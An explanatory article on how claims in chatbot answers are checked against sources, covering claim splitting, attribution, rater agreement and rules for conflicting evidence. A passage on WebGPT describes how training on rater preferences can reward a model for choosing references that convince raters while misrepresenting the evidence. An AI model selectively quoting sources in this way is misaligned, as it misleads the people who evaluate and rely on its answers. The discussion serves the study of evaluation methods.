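# Checking AI-generated claims when sources conflict, are out of date or are wrong

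## How claims are checked against sources, and how sources come to disagree

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers that sometimes contain factual errors. To find and count these errors, researchers and AI companies take individual checkable statements, called claims, from the answers and compare them with outside sources, such as an encyclopedia or the pages a search engine returns. Some of the judging is done by raters, people who are usually paid to assess answers, and much of it by checkers, automated systems that are mostly language models with access to search. The comparison is fairly simple when the sources are correct and agree. When sources disagree, are out of date or are wrong, the verdict depends on a rule for handling them, and researchers have not settled on one.

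### From an answer to a score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* came out, and the chatbot answers: "Season 5 came out on May 30, 2017. It has nine episodes and drew a bigger audience than season 4." The answer is made up for this example, but *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used the question, along with pages that Google returned for it, to study what models do when their sources conflict.

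The first step in checking the answer is to split it into its three claims, about the date, the episodes and the audience. Splitting this finely became common practice after *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) broke AI-written biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. Whole sentences were too coarse because a ChatGPT sentence of that time held 4.4 such pieces on average, and in 40% of sentences some pieces had support and others did not. Splitting can also go too far. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that one earlier procedure had produced "3.2 is a number" as a claim to check, as well as four overlapping claims about a single museum. It kept only claims that describe one event or state, with the time, place and other details needed to identify it. Each claim must also make sense on its own, since "it has nine episodes" is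 useless as a search query until someone replaces "it" with the name of the season.

The next step is to search for evidence. Song and colleagues entered the claim itself into Google and gave the checker the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. Min and colleagues used only the English Wikipedia. In the system card for its GPT-5 models (2025), a safety report released with them, OpenAI described a checker that could search more freely. A language model received claims in batches of ten, browsed the web with a limit of three searches per claim, and returned excerpts and links with each verdict.

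Suppose the search for the *Prison Break* claims returns two of the pages in the Google study. One lists a season of nine episodes that premiered on April 4, 2017 and ended on May 30. The other gives May 30 as the release date. Neither page has any information about audiences.

Checkers usually label a claim *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough evidence*. The claim of nine episodes is supported, and the audience claim gets "not enough evidence". Song and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the results back every part of it and contradict none, and as contradicted if some result contradicts at least one part. They count it as inconclusive if the results leave some part open, or if different results support and contradict the same part. *ElementCheck* (2026) gives its checker much the same instructions. Under these definitions the date also gets "not enough evidence", so the label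 covers both a lack of evidence and a conflict between two pages that each give a definite date.

Song and colleagues had raters judge 320 claims against search results. The raters found support for 55%, a contradiction for 2.8%, and evidence on both sides for 2.2% (seven claims). The remaining 40% had some part that no result settled. Because contradictions were so few, Song and colleagues merged everything other than "supported" into an "unsupported" label. In a score built on that label, an unsupported claim is usually one for which nobody found a suitable page, and it has seldom been shown to be false.

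The last step turns verdicts into a number. Min and colleagues divide the supported claims in an answer by all the claims in it,

f(y) = (supported claims in answer y) / (all claims in answer y),

and average over the answers, leaving out the prompts that the model declined to answer. The invented answer scores 1/3 if the checker withholds support from the date, and 2/3 if it accepts the date on the strength of the second page. One decision about one conflict doubles the score. Every claim has equal weight here, and a model can score well by making few claims, so Song and colleagues combine this fraction with a second one that rewards an answer for containing enough supported claims. OpenAI reports the opposite quantity, the share of claims that contain errors.

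Min and colleagues first paid freelancers 15 to 25 dollars an hour to rate answers, at a cost of about 4 dollars per answer. Pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on which model had written the answer. They then built an automated version and ran it on 6,500 answers from 13 models, which they estimated would have cost 26,000 dollars with human raters. OpenAI ran a checker on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, had people judge the same claims independently, and found 75% agreement. Its staff reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the checker tended to catch more errors than the people did. That is the company's assessment of its own tool, but it also shows that human verdicts are an unreliable standard for judging a checker's accuracy.

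In all these cases the scores measure models, but verdicts can also train them. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a method in which a program retrieves documents related to an answer, checks the answer against them, and gives a reward of 0 or 1 as a stand-in for factual correctness. The model learns from these rewards which answers to produce, so a checker that accepts the May 30 date would reward the model for writing it.

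### Support and truth

A source supports a claim if a reader who accepts the source would accept the claim. A source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one.

The second *Prison Break* page supports a wrong date, perhaps because its writer confused the premiere with the finale. Min and colleagues found a similar case in Wikipedia. An AI answer said the film *Kick* won Sajid Nadiadwala "various" awards for a first-time director, and a sentence in Wikipedia agreed, but a table there correctly showed only one. A checker who read the sentence and missed the table would have accepted the claim. These are cases of false support, in which a source appears to back a false claim. False support can also arise without an error in the source, if the checker misreads it or doesn't notice its age. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026)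 includes cases where the checker accepted ambiguous or outdated evidence.

A true claim can also fail to find support. Raters working for Min and colleagues judged the claim that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul* to be unsupported. The claim was correct according to Wikipedia, but the information was in the article on *Românul*, not the one on Arbore. A source can even contradict a true claim because it is out of date. If 38 countries now recognise same-sex marriage, a page written when there were 35 will give a different number from a correct claim.

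Min and colleagues dealt with this by asking only whether a given source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, because they held that truthfulness should depend on a source that the users trust. OpenAI's instructions go further and ask for "true", "false" or "unsure". But the checker there also has only web pages to go on, so a verdict of "true" amounts to finding that the pages support the claim and deciding to believe them.

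### Five ways for sources to differ

Min and colleagues assumed that the pieces of information in their source do not conflict. This is reasonable for biographies checked against one encyclopedia, but sources on the open web can contradict each other. Checkers typically kept the assumption anyway, as Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) noted in *FACTREASONER*.

Cattan and colleagues studied conflicts between sources. They collected 458 search queries, with an average of about nine Google results each, and had trained annotators sort each set of results into one of five types. For each type, they specified how a sensible person would respond.

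Under *no conflict*, the pages give the same answer, though the wording or level of detail may differ. For "When did the Titanic set sail?", one page gives Wednesday, April 10, 1912 and another gives April 1912. A third page has the ship anchoring at Queenstown on April 11. That is a different event, so the pages don't disagree, though a careless checker might take it as evidence that the ship set sail on April 11. The right response is to answer without hedging.

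*Complementary information* means that the answers differ but one person could reasonably accept them all, usually because the question left something open. Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city, and the biggest airport in the world is in Saudi Arabia by land area and in Atlanta by passenger traffic. The response should combine such answers rather than present them as a disagreement. Someone checking a claim might mistakenly count a page that names the Atlanta airport as evidence against one that names the Saudi airport.

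The type is *conflicting opinions or research outcomes* if nobody could accept all the answers at once, because the subject is contested or the research points both ways. For example, sources disagree on whether fasting helps people with diabetes. One page reports small human studies with weight loss and a lower need for insulin, another advises people with diabetes against the diet, and a third calls it an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. Cattan and colleagues want a neutral summary of the sides. One could question the label here, since a doctor might believe both that fasting lowers weight and that most diabetic patients should avoid it. Cattan and colleagues concede that the line between this type and the previous one is subtle. Models have trouble with the whole classification, and the best one that Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why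 Sources Conflict?* picked the right type for 70% of queries.

The remaining types concern questions with one right answer. With *outdated information*, the answer has changed but some pages still give the old one. For example, a search for how many countries recognise same-sex marriage returned 37, 38 and 35. The response should give the most recent figure and may also mention the older ones. With *misinformation*, at least one page is probably false or misleading, intentionally or not, and the response should ignore it. The *Prison Break* question is an example. Cattan and colleagues faulted a sample answer that gave the correct premiere date but added, from the other page, that the season came out on May 30.

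These types describe questions, but they also apply to claims. In each of the last three types, a checker may find one page that supports a claim and one that contradicts it. Yet the *Prison Break* date deserves to be refuted, the number of countries depends on the day at which the claim is meant to be true, and the claim about fasting may deserve no firm verdict. A checker that records only "supports" and "contradicts" cannot tell these situations apart. It also cannot always tell whether the sources conflict. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the Google snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. Checkers that use only snippets, like the one Song and colleagues built, can mistake such differences for conflicts.

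### Conflict over one claim and conflict across its parts

Disagreement can also come from the claim rather than from the pages. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about fact-checking on social media, gives the example of a post claiming that a new study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. A search finds a widely shared headline that treats the study as a vindication of earlier anti-vaccine claims, as well as statements from the journal and from epidemiologists that the study shows no causal link. This is an evidence-level conflict, in which retrieved pages take opposite sides on the same fact.

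But the post also makes two claims, that excess deaths rose and that vaccines caused the rise. The evidence may support the first and refute the second. Both verdicts can be right, but one counts toward calling the whole post true and the other toward calling it false. Zhang and colleagues call this an aggregation-level conflict. In their notation, a claim C splits into parts s₁ to sₙ, and each part sᵢ has its own set of evidence Eᵢ. An evidence-level conflict exists when a single Eᵢ contains pages that support sᵢ and pages that refute it. An aggregation-level conflict exists when the verdicts on the parts have opposing implications for C.

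A checker that does not split the claim may miss the second problem. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), scientific claims often bundle two or three facts into a sentence, and strong evidence for two of them can outweigh evidence against the third, so the whole claim is wrongly labelled "supported". Splitting exposes the weak part, but *CREDENCE* then recombines the parts by majority vote, which would still pass a claim with two supported parts and one refuted. Averaging can also mislead, because under the equal weights of Min and colleagues the vaccine post would score one half, even though the false causal claim is its whole point.

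Splitting claims into smaller parts therefore helps with compound claims but not with the *Prison Break* date, which can't be split further.

### Five views of what a judge should do

There are five main views of how a rater or checker should judge a claim when sources disagree about it. The narrowest is attribution, in which the judge decides only whether an identified source, such as the one the answer cites, supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. Under the any-support rule, a claim passes if at least one retrieved source supports it, which matches the definition of support that Marinescu and colleagues give for earlier checkers. In the third, the judge follows the more credible source, where credibility means how far a source deserves belief before anyone examines what it says about this claim. In the fourth, the judge weighs all the retrieved evidence and accepts the claim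 if the balance is in its favour. In the fifth, the answer should report the disagreement instead of settling it, and the judge should mark the answer on how well it does so.

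## Judging only whether the cited source backs the claim

A judge who checks only attribution reads only the page the answer cites. If a chatbot writes that season 5 of *Prison Break* came out on May 30, 2017 and links to a page that gives that date, the claim passes, even if another page correctly puts the premiere on April 4. People who favour attribution accept such results because they think raters can reliably judge whether a source supports a claim but often can't judge whether the claim is true.

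### The case for the narrow question

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues argued for this kind of check in *WebGPT* (2021), when they needed people to grade the answers of a language model they were training at OpenAI to research questions on the web. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and finding out whether they are true often takes expertise, even with a search engine. Reading a few passages and judging how well they back a claim is much easier. It is also easier to write unambiguous instructions for this task, so raters should agree more often, and a model learns more from ratings that agree. Readers can also open the same sources and judge for themselves.

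This argument is especially strong when sources conflict. Suppose an answer says that small studies of fasting in people with diabetes found weight loss, and cites a page about those studies. One rater may think fasting is dangerous and another may strongly favor it, but they can still agree on whether the page reports weight loss. They would probably disagree if asked whether fasting helps people with diabetes.

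Checking attribution is also an easy way to catch fabricated sources, which are a serious error. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public database that in November 2026 listed 2,292 court cases, in more than 40 countries, involving AI-fabricated or suspect content. In one American case, eight of the nine citations that a law firm's AI tool produced were fictitious. A checker doesn't need legal training to find that a cited judgment doesn't exist. Models also add unsupported claims when they summarize a document they have been given. *GauntletScore* cites October 2026 figures from Vectara's leaderboard for such summaries, on which the latest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

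The benefit to readers is less certain. *SourceBench* (2026) cites research in which citations alone raised users' trust significantly, even when users did not rigorously check the sources. Nakano and colleagues also worried that citations would make answers look more authoritative and lead people to rely on them too much. A source protects readers who open it, but for those who don't, a link to a bad page may do more harm than no link.

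### What "according to" requires

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned attribution into a formal definition, which they call Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). In the simple case, let s be a sentence that makes sense on its own once one knows the time t at which to interpret it, and let P be the passages that the system supplies along with it. The pair (s, t) is attributable to P if a generic hearer, with a chosen level of confidence, would affirm the statement

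"According to P, s",

with s interpreted at time t. For example, s might be the sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released", and P a Wikipedia paragraph according to which Harrison was born in February 1943 and released the album in November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give his age, but a reader can work it out, so the sentence passes.

The time t fixes what a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" means. It doesn't guarantee that the source P is current, because the definition doesn't require P to date from around t.

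Sentences in a conversation often depend on earlier ones. If the user asks how old Harrison was when the album came out and the system replies "he was 25 years old", someone has to fill in who "he" is and when he was 25 before checking the reply. Rashkin and colleagues call the filled-in sentence an *explicature*. Their full definition of attribution has four conditions: the system supplies the source text P, the sentence can be understood in context, its explicature is a statement that makes sense on its own, and the explicature is attributable to P. A follow-up such as "Have you heard that album?" doesn't meet the third condition because it is a question.

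Raters judge each answer in two stages. They first see the answer without the source and say whether they can understand all of it. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at this stage because raters might otherwise use it to fill in whatever the answer left unclear. Raters then see the source and answer yes or no to whether it fully supports all the information in the answer. They answer no if even one detail is unsupported, the wording is misleading or context is missing. The instructions include a test from journalism, which is to consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation.

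The definition of AIS deliberately excludes whether the answer is factual, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to separate measures. They assume that the source is a suitable reference, and note that a real system may select its sources for trustworthiness. By their own account, AIS covers only part of a factual check.

This matters when sources conflict, because a page outside P can't affect the verdict, however good it is. If P contains both *Prison Break* pages, a hearer would be unlikely to affirm that "according to P" the season came out on May 30. So a system that cites both pages may fail, while one that cites only the wrong page passes.

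A true claim can also fail if the cited source doesn't fully support it. One human-written answer in the data traced the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" to the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The accompanying passage, about Liverpool Football Club, mentions the musical but not the year, so raters marked the answer as not attributable. In a set of human-written conversations meant to be both informative and engaging, only about 16% of the replies passed, because the writers had often mixed in their own thoughts and experiences.

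Agreement between the annotators was good. Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, none with a background in linguistics, did the rating, five to each example. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer on attribution 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters always agree, was between 0.69 and 0.79. The freelancers who checked biographies against Wikipedia for Min and colleagues agreed about as often.

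This kind of rating still takes practice. In a pilot, the annotators had to justify each rating in writing, and the researchers revised the instructions in response. For conversations, the average time per item then fell from 137 seconds to 73 as the annotators gained experience. When two of the researchers rated 50 examples from each of two datasets, they agreed with individual annotators on 86% of the attribution verdicts in one and 78% in the other. The researchers tended to be stricter. In one passage, the sentence about a charity fund calls its founder only "mayer". The annotators accepted the passage as support for an answer about the singer John Mayer, but the researchers did not, apparently because the surname alone left some doubt.

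Raters rely on some outside knowledge even when their instructions are careful. For example, a passage might give the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim might be that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim means the theatrical versions.

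### How WebGPT's raters compared answers

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web through Bing, follow links and save passages, which it then used as references when writing an answer. Most of its questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. To teach the model which answers were better, Nakano and colleagues had contractors compare two answers to the same question, each with its own references.

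A contractor first read the question and could flag it if it made no sense or should not get an answer, which ended the task. Otherwise, the contractor read the first answer and its references, and rated the trustworthiness of each reference the answer relied on. The contractor then marked how well supported each claim in the answer was and how relevant it was to the question. After doing the same for the second answer, the contractor compared the two on several points, including coherence and the amount of unsupported and irrelevant information. Finally, the contractor rated which answer was more useful overall on a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better". The instructions suggested a rough order of priorities for this rating, with unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer dealt with the core of the question.

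Contractors did not have to do independent research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. This test is broader than AIS, since a page that the rater distrusts does not count as support. Raters are still judging the references that the model chose, and a rater who found nothing suspicious in the May 30 page would have no reason to look for another.

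The detailed criteria were in a separate instruction document. Nakano and colleagues describe rating trustworthiness as one of several difficult judgment calls that they did not expect everyone to agree with. In its post announcing WebGPT, OpenAI lists some of these as open questions, such as what makes a source reliable and which claims are too obvious to need support. So the procedure made claims easier to rate partly by moving a hard question into the instructions.

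The contractors produced 21,548 comparisons at about ten minutes each. They didn't need to know the subject, but the work was not unskilled, and they usually had at least an undergraduate degree. Contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, with half an agreement counted when one rater chose a tie and the other had a preference. They compared whole answers on usefulness and coherence as well as support, so these rates are not comparable with the 88% to 92% that Rashkin and colleagues found for a yes-or-no question about a source. Nakano and colleagues' claim that references make raters agree more is plausible but untested by their own figures, because they report no agreement rate for raters working without references.

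Only the final rating went into training, and the researchers merged "much better" with "better". The ratings of trustworthiness and support affected the model only as far as they shaped a contractor's overall opinion, and for most of the project they were optional in nine tasks out of ten. The researchers also tried having the reward model (the program that learns to predict which answer people will prefer) predict some of the other ratings, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. OpenAI conceded that the model had probably picked up little of the nuance in the instructions, since it still made basic errors.

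The trained model did well by this standard. Raters preferred its answers to answers written by people using the same browser 56% of the time. A separate group of contractors preferred its answers, without the references, to the most popular Reddit replies 69% of the time. This group did check facts with a search engine, but under a generous rule they accepted any answer that had been accurate at some point in the last ten years.

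### Supported answers that are false

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) narrowed the evidence further in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their DeepMind model, GopherCite, backed its answer to a question with a word-for-word quotation from a page that Google had returned. Raters could work faster with a short quotation than with a link to a whole page.

Raters marked an answer as *plausible* if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and as *supported* if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. But the instructions also told them to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. This departs from the idea of "according to P", because the rater is then relying on memory instead of the source. The rule presumably kept some falsehoods out of the training data, but it also makes the verdict depend on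 the rater, since a fan of *Prison Break* would reject the May 30 date and most other people would accept it.

Raters judged the answers from GopherCite's best version both plausible and supported 80% of the time on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Answers and passages that human annotators had picked for the same questions scored 83.5%. On 121 questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, which call for explanations, GopherCite's best figure was 67%. Menick and colleagues also let the system reply "I don't know" when its reward model gave an answer a low score. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the figures for the rest rose to 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on "Explain Like I'm Five".

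Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. GopherCite showed no improvement in truthfulness, and its answers seldom counted as truthful. The researchers explain that rating whether a source supports an answer does not distinguish well between what is true and what a document says, possibly about a fictional world. GopherCite had no safeguard against this because it used pages from anywhere. Better sources alone might not have been enough, because the model sometimes picked misleading evidence from authoritative ones too.

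WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA. Its largest version gave true answers 75% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. It outperformed every GPT-3 model tested, but not people. Nakano and colleagues attributed its lead over GPT-3 to a preference for reliable sources, which came from Bing's filtering and the instructions to raters. The two systems differed in their underlying models, search engines and training, so the comparison can't show that rating the trustworthiness of references caused the improvement. The result is consistent with Rashkin and colleagues' view that checking whether a source supports a claim needs to be accompanied by a separate judgment of the source.

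### The problem of choosing one's own references

WebGPT still failed at times. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that you can "make a wish come true by the power of thought", whereas GPT-3 replied "I have no comment". Nakano and colleagues used this example to show what happens when the model quotes from unreliable sources. A rater who examined the source closely would presumably have given the answer a lower rating.

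They thought another problem would get worse as models improved. The rater sees only the passages the model chooses to save. Training rewards the answer the rater prefers, so it favours references that raters find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. A model that answers a question about fasting and diabetes could quote the page that calls fasting an effective treatment and leave out the page that advises people with diabetes against it. Each claim would have support from a respectable source, and a rater following the instructions carefully would find nothing wrong.

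Nakano and colleagues point to WebGPT's habit of accepting the assumptions in a question as an early sign of this. They asked it 60 questions, covering ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, each in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming way. The affirming question about the moon landing, for example, was why the government faked it. Affirming questions seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, but there was no clear evidence that the wording changed how often the model endorsed or refuted the belief itself, and the researchers considered the experiment too small for firm conclusions. They did not measure how often WebGPT's references misrepresented the evidence as a whole, so the objection rests mainly on the incentive. OpenAI's post was blunter, predicting that having models cite sources would eventually "not be enough to evaluate factual accuracy".

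The objection applies only when the model picks the evidence the judge sees, so training methods that compute rewards from a separate search don't create this incentive.

Nakano and colleagues suggest debate as a remedy, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim. Menick and colleagues also mention it as a possible way to keep quotations from misleading people. In the *Prison Break* case, a model arguing against the May 30 date would produce the page with the April premiere. That would help, but the task would lose the simplicity that made attribution attractive. The rater would have two pages supporting different dates and would have to decide which to believe. Judging support doesn't help with that decision, so the rater would need to assess the sources' credibility or the balance of evidence.

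### People and models as judges of support

Language models now do much of this judging. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a large comparison between one such model and human judges. It comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations for search technology, and covers answers from 45 systems to 36 queries from Bing's logs. Human judges and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, each decided whether the first passage cited for a sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all.

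When the human judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, they chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of 6,742 sentences. Labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have matched about a third of the time. GPT-4o gave the higher level of support in 31% of cases and the human in 13%. For a different group of queries, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, and the match rose to 72%, though some of them may simply have gone along with it. These results suggest that it isn't easy to agree on support. The task was harder than the one that Rashkin and colleagues set, with three labels instead of two and often subjective queries.

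Human judges and GPT-4o did rank the 45 systems in much the same order. When Thakur and colleagues scored each system from the labels, the rank correlation between human and GPT-4o scores (1 means an identical order) was about 0.88 in the from-scratch condition. For single answers it was only about 0.5. A checker with this record is useful for comparing systems but much less useful for deciding whether a cited source supports a particular sentence.

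To find out who was right, another person re-examined 537 of the disagreements. In the from-scratch condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original human judge in 31%. Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges, but the result rests on one person's opinion and covers only cases where the first two judges disagreed. The mistakes they describe are more informative. GPT-4o confused police with security specialists and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. The human judges overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also sometimes marked a sentence as fully supported when nothing in the passage backed it, probably because they remembered the fact from elsewhere.

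More recent results come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines eleven datasets of claims, each with a document and a human verdict on whether the document supports the claim. Checkers are scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. A checker that accepts everything gets 50. In mid-November 2026 the best published average on the leaderboard was 79.5, and the next four systems were all within a point of it. All five are "decision models", which return a probability for a fixed question instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51 for a system that combines several models and was built by the company they work for. They acknowledge that this score is statistically indistinguishable from the leader's.

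These averages combine very different scores. The six best published systems score about 90 on one of the datasets but only 59 to 61 on another, ExpertQA, which is not far above guessing. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the human verdicts used as the answer key. The benchmark supplies the document for every claim, so Hobbs and Hinson had to switch off the parts of their system that search the web and weigh sources against each other. A checker with a perfect score could still accept the May 30 date if it was given the wrong page.

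Checkers with similar scores can make different mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial decision models separately, and each accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones. A general-purpose model was stricter. Their combined system counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree on it. Compared with the stricter model, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2 points fewer of the unsupported ones. They argue that this choice is justified because false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker.

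## Accepting a claim when any search result supports it

A checker that runs its own search doesn't depend on the page a chatbot cited, but it needs a rule for turning several search results into one verdict. The simplest rule is to accept the claim if any result supports it.

Marinescu and colleagues state this any-support rule formally when they describe the checkers that came before their own. Let C be a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia or a set of Google results. A claim a counts as supported if

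C contains at least one passage that undebatably supports a,

and as not supported otherwise. The factual precision of an answer is then the fraction from the first section, supported claims divided by all claims, with this meaning of "supported" filled in.

The word "undebatably" applies only to the supporting passage. The definition sets no condition on the other passages, so two claims that can't both be true can both pass. An answer that gave April 4 as the release date of the *Prison Break* season in one sentence and May 30 in another would get credit for both. Because one supporting passage is enough, reading more pages can turn an unsupported claim into a supported one but never the reverse, so the precision of a given answer can't fall as the checker keeps searching.

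Marinescu and colleagues point out that the definition assumes a source without conflicts. If that assumption held, the rule would be harmless, because no page would contradict a claim that another page supported.

### How three checkers treat disagreement

The any-support rule only roughly describes the earlier checkers. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, from 2023 and 2024, each handle disagreement differently.

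Min and colleagues define FActScore, their checker for biographies, on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that pieces of information in the source "do not conflict or overlap with each other". The automated version retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia article, puts them in a single prompt with the claim, and asks a language model "True or False?" The prompt has no instructions for passages that disagree, so the model resolves any conflict without guidance, and nothing in the procedure shows whether it accepted the first supporting passage or weighed them all.

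Conflicts are rare when every passage comes from one article, but they still occur. In the article on Tim Fischer, an Australian ambassador to the Holy See, the text gave his term as 2009 to 2012, while a table gave 2008 to 2012. Two raters who checked the same claim about his term reached different verdicts. The any-support rule would accept either starting year.

The assumption that support is beyond dispute also sometimes fails. Min and colleagues looked at cases where two raters disagreed and traced about 70% of them to debatable claims. For example, one claim called Gerhard Fischer an inventor, as does the title of his Wikipedia article, but he commercialized the metal detector after others had invented it. They considered such cases rare in biographies, but they advise against using FActScore for nuanced or debatable facts, or with a source whose texts often conflict.

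SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, applied the method to Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, drops claims it classifies as irrelevant, and labels the rest as supported or not supported. It has no label for conflicting evidence, so a claim on which sources disagree must get one of these two labels. Marinescu and colleagues list SAFE among the checkers that typically assume the retrieved information does not conflict, but this general remark about a group of systems is weaker evidence than a published instruction would be.

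VeriScore, the checker of Song and colleagues, accepts a claim only if the search results support every part of it and contradict none. One supporting result is enough for each part, but VeriScore does not follow the any-support rule, because a claim with evidence both for and against it fails. Its support requirement is looser than the definition that Marinescu and colleagues give, because no single page has to support the whole claim. For example, one page can name a company's founder and another can give the year it was founded.

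VeriScore allows for disagreement between sources, but it relies on the judging model to recognise a good one. The prompt includes an instruction to consider "whether the link of the search result is of a trustworthy source", but no list of trustworthy sites or procedure for comparing them. The model therefore has to decide from a web address, a title and a snippet.

Different instructions can change a score considerably. Marinescu and colleagues ran the FActScore and VeriScore prompts on the same claims, with the same Google results and judging model (Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta). The claims came from AI answers to 200 questions from a history forum. The FActScore prompt gave an average precision of 82%, and the stricter VeriScore prompt gave 66%. Conflicting evidence may explain little of this gap, because the VeriScore prompt also tells the model to withhold support when the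 evidence is incomplete, and to give both cases the same label.

More recent checkers differ in the same ways. *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates the three FActScore assumptions, including the absence of conflict. FactVerify, which Bayat and colleagues published in 2025, has the model summarize each piece of evidence and then choose "supported", "contradicted" or "undecided". It defines "undecided" as insufficient evidence and doesn't specify which label applies when one page supports the claim and another contradicts it. The stricter VeriScore is still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is an attempt to speed it up, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main measure of factuality, with GPT-5 as the judge. Marinescu and colleagues keep the any-support definition for precision, but their own system weighs the evidence on both sides. In these recent papers, the rule remains mostly as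 a definition or an unstated default, and none of the published prompts tells a model to ignore contradicting pages.

### The case for accepting one good page

The rule is reasonable for settled facts, such as a premiere date or a birthplace, if most pages about them are right. One clear page is then good evidence, and requiring more would mainly rule out claims that few people have written about.

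Conflicts were rare in Song and colleagues' data, where only seven of 320 claims had evidence both for and against them. Three raters independently judged a subset of 50 claims and unanimously found 15 inconclusive, none of them because results conflicted.

These counts give an estimate of how many of the 320 claims each rule would accept. VeriScore's own rule accepts 176, or 55%. The any-support rule would add at most the seven disputed claims, bringing the total to 57%. A rule that accepts any claim the results don't contradict would accept up to 304, or 95%, because it also passes claims the results neither support nor contradict. On this sample, the any-support rule accepts very few claims that VeriScore's rule rejects, while the no-contradiction rule is close to useless.

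Sources often neither support nor contradict a claim, because people seldom publish denials of claims that nobody has made. One AI-written biography credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her Wikipedia article doesn't mention the film, and the article on the film doesn't mention her. A reader can reasonably conclude that the claim is false, but neither article contradicts it. A checker who requires support from at least one source would reject the claim, while one who only looks for contradictions would accept it.

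Relevant pages are also scarce. The raters marked each search result as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither. The first result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, the next four more than 30% each, the sixth to ninth between 27% and 29%, and the tenth 13.3%. On average, only about three of the ten results did either, so a rule that required support from most of the ten would reject nearly every claim.

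Stricter rules are most likely to wrongly reject claims that are true but obscure. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and searched the rest of the web for them. They found support for three, including the claim that the campaigner Hibo Wardere had published a memoir called *Cut*, which they found in Google Books. A checker that accepted any good page would have passed that claim if its search had reached the listing, but one that required two pages might have failed it.

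Further searching doesn't necessarily help. Song and colleagues read the full pages behind the search snippets for 15 claims that their raters had found inconclusive. Two of the claims were too vague to check. The pages confirmed one, that Google Angular, a software framework, supports a technique called dependency injection. A notice at the bottom of one page supplied the missing detail, that Google maintains Angular. For the other twelve, more searching turned up weak evidence against one and nothing on the rest.

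Finally, if one contradicting page is enough to reject a claim, a weak contradiction can get a claim rejected. One of the worked examples that the VeriScore prompt gives the model to imitate tests the claim that Vikings used their longships to transport livestock. Song and colleagues print only one search result for it, an answer on Quora, where anyone can reply to questions. According to that answer, the Vikings moved horses in boats "very similar to Viking longships" but with flat flooring. The example labels the claim as contradicted. The results left out of the printed prompt may have been stronger, but the Quora answer alone hardly shows that longships never carried livestock, and it is an odd example for a prompt that asks for trustworthy sources.

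### How false support adds up

The case against the rule comes from false claims. Suppose a claim is false and the checker reads k pages. Each page falsely supports the claim with probability q, independently of the others. A given page fails to support the claim with probability 1 − q, and all k pages fail to support it with probability (1 − q)^k. The any-support rule accepts the claim in every other case, so

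probability of accepting the false claim = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

If q = 0.05, checking one page gives a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. The chance rises to about 23% with five pages (1 − 0.95^5) and about 40% with ten. With fourteen pages, the checker is more likely to accept the false claim than to reject it. Keeping the chance at 5% with ten pages would require a q of about 0.5%. The 0.05 is only an illustration, but for any q above zero the chance of error grows with every page.

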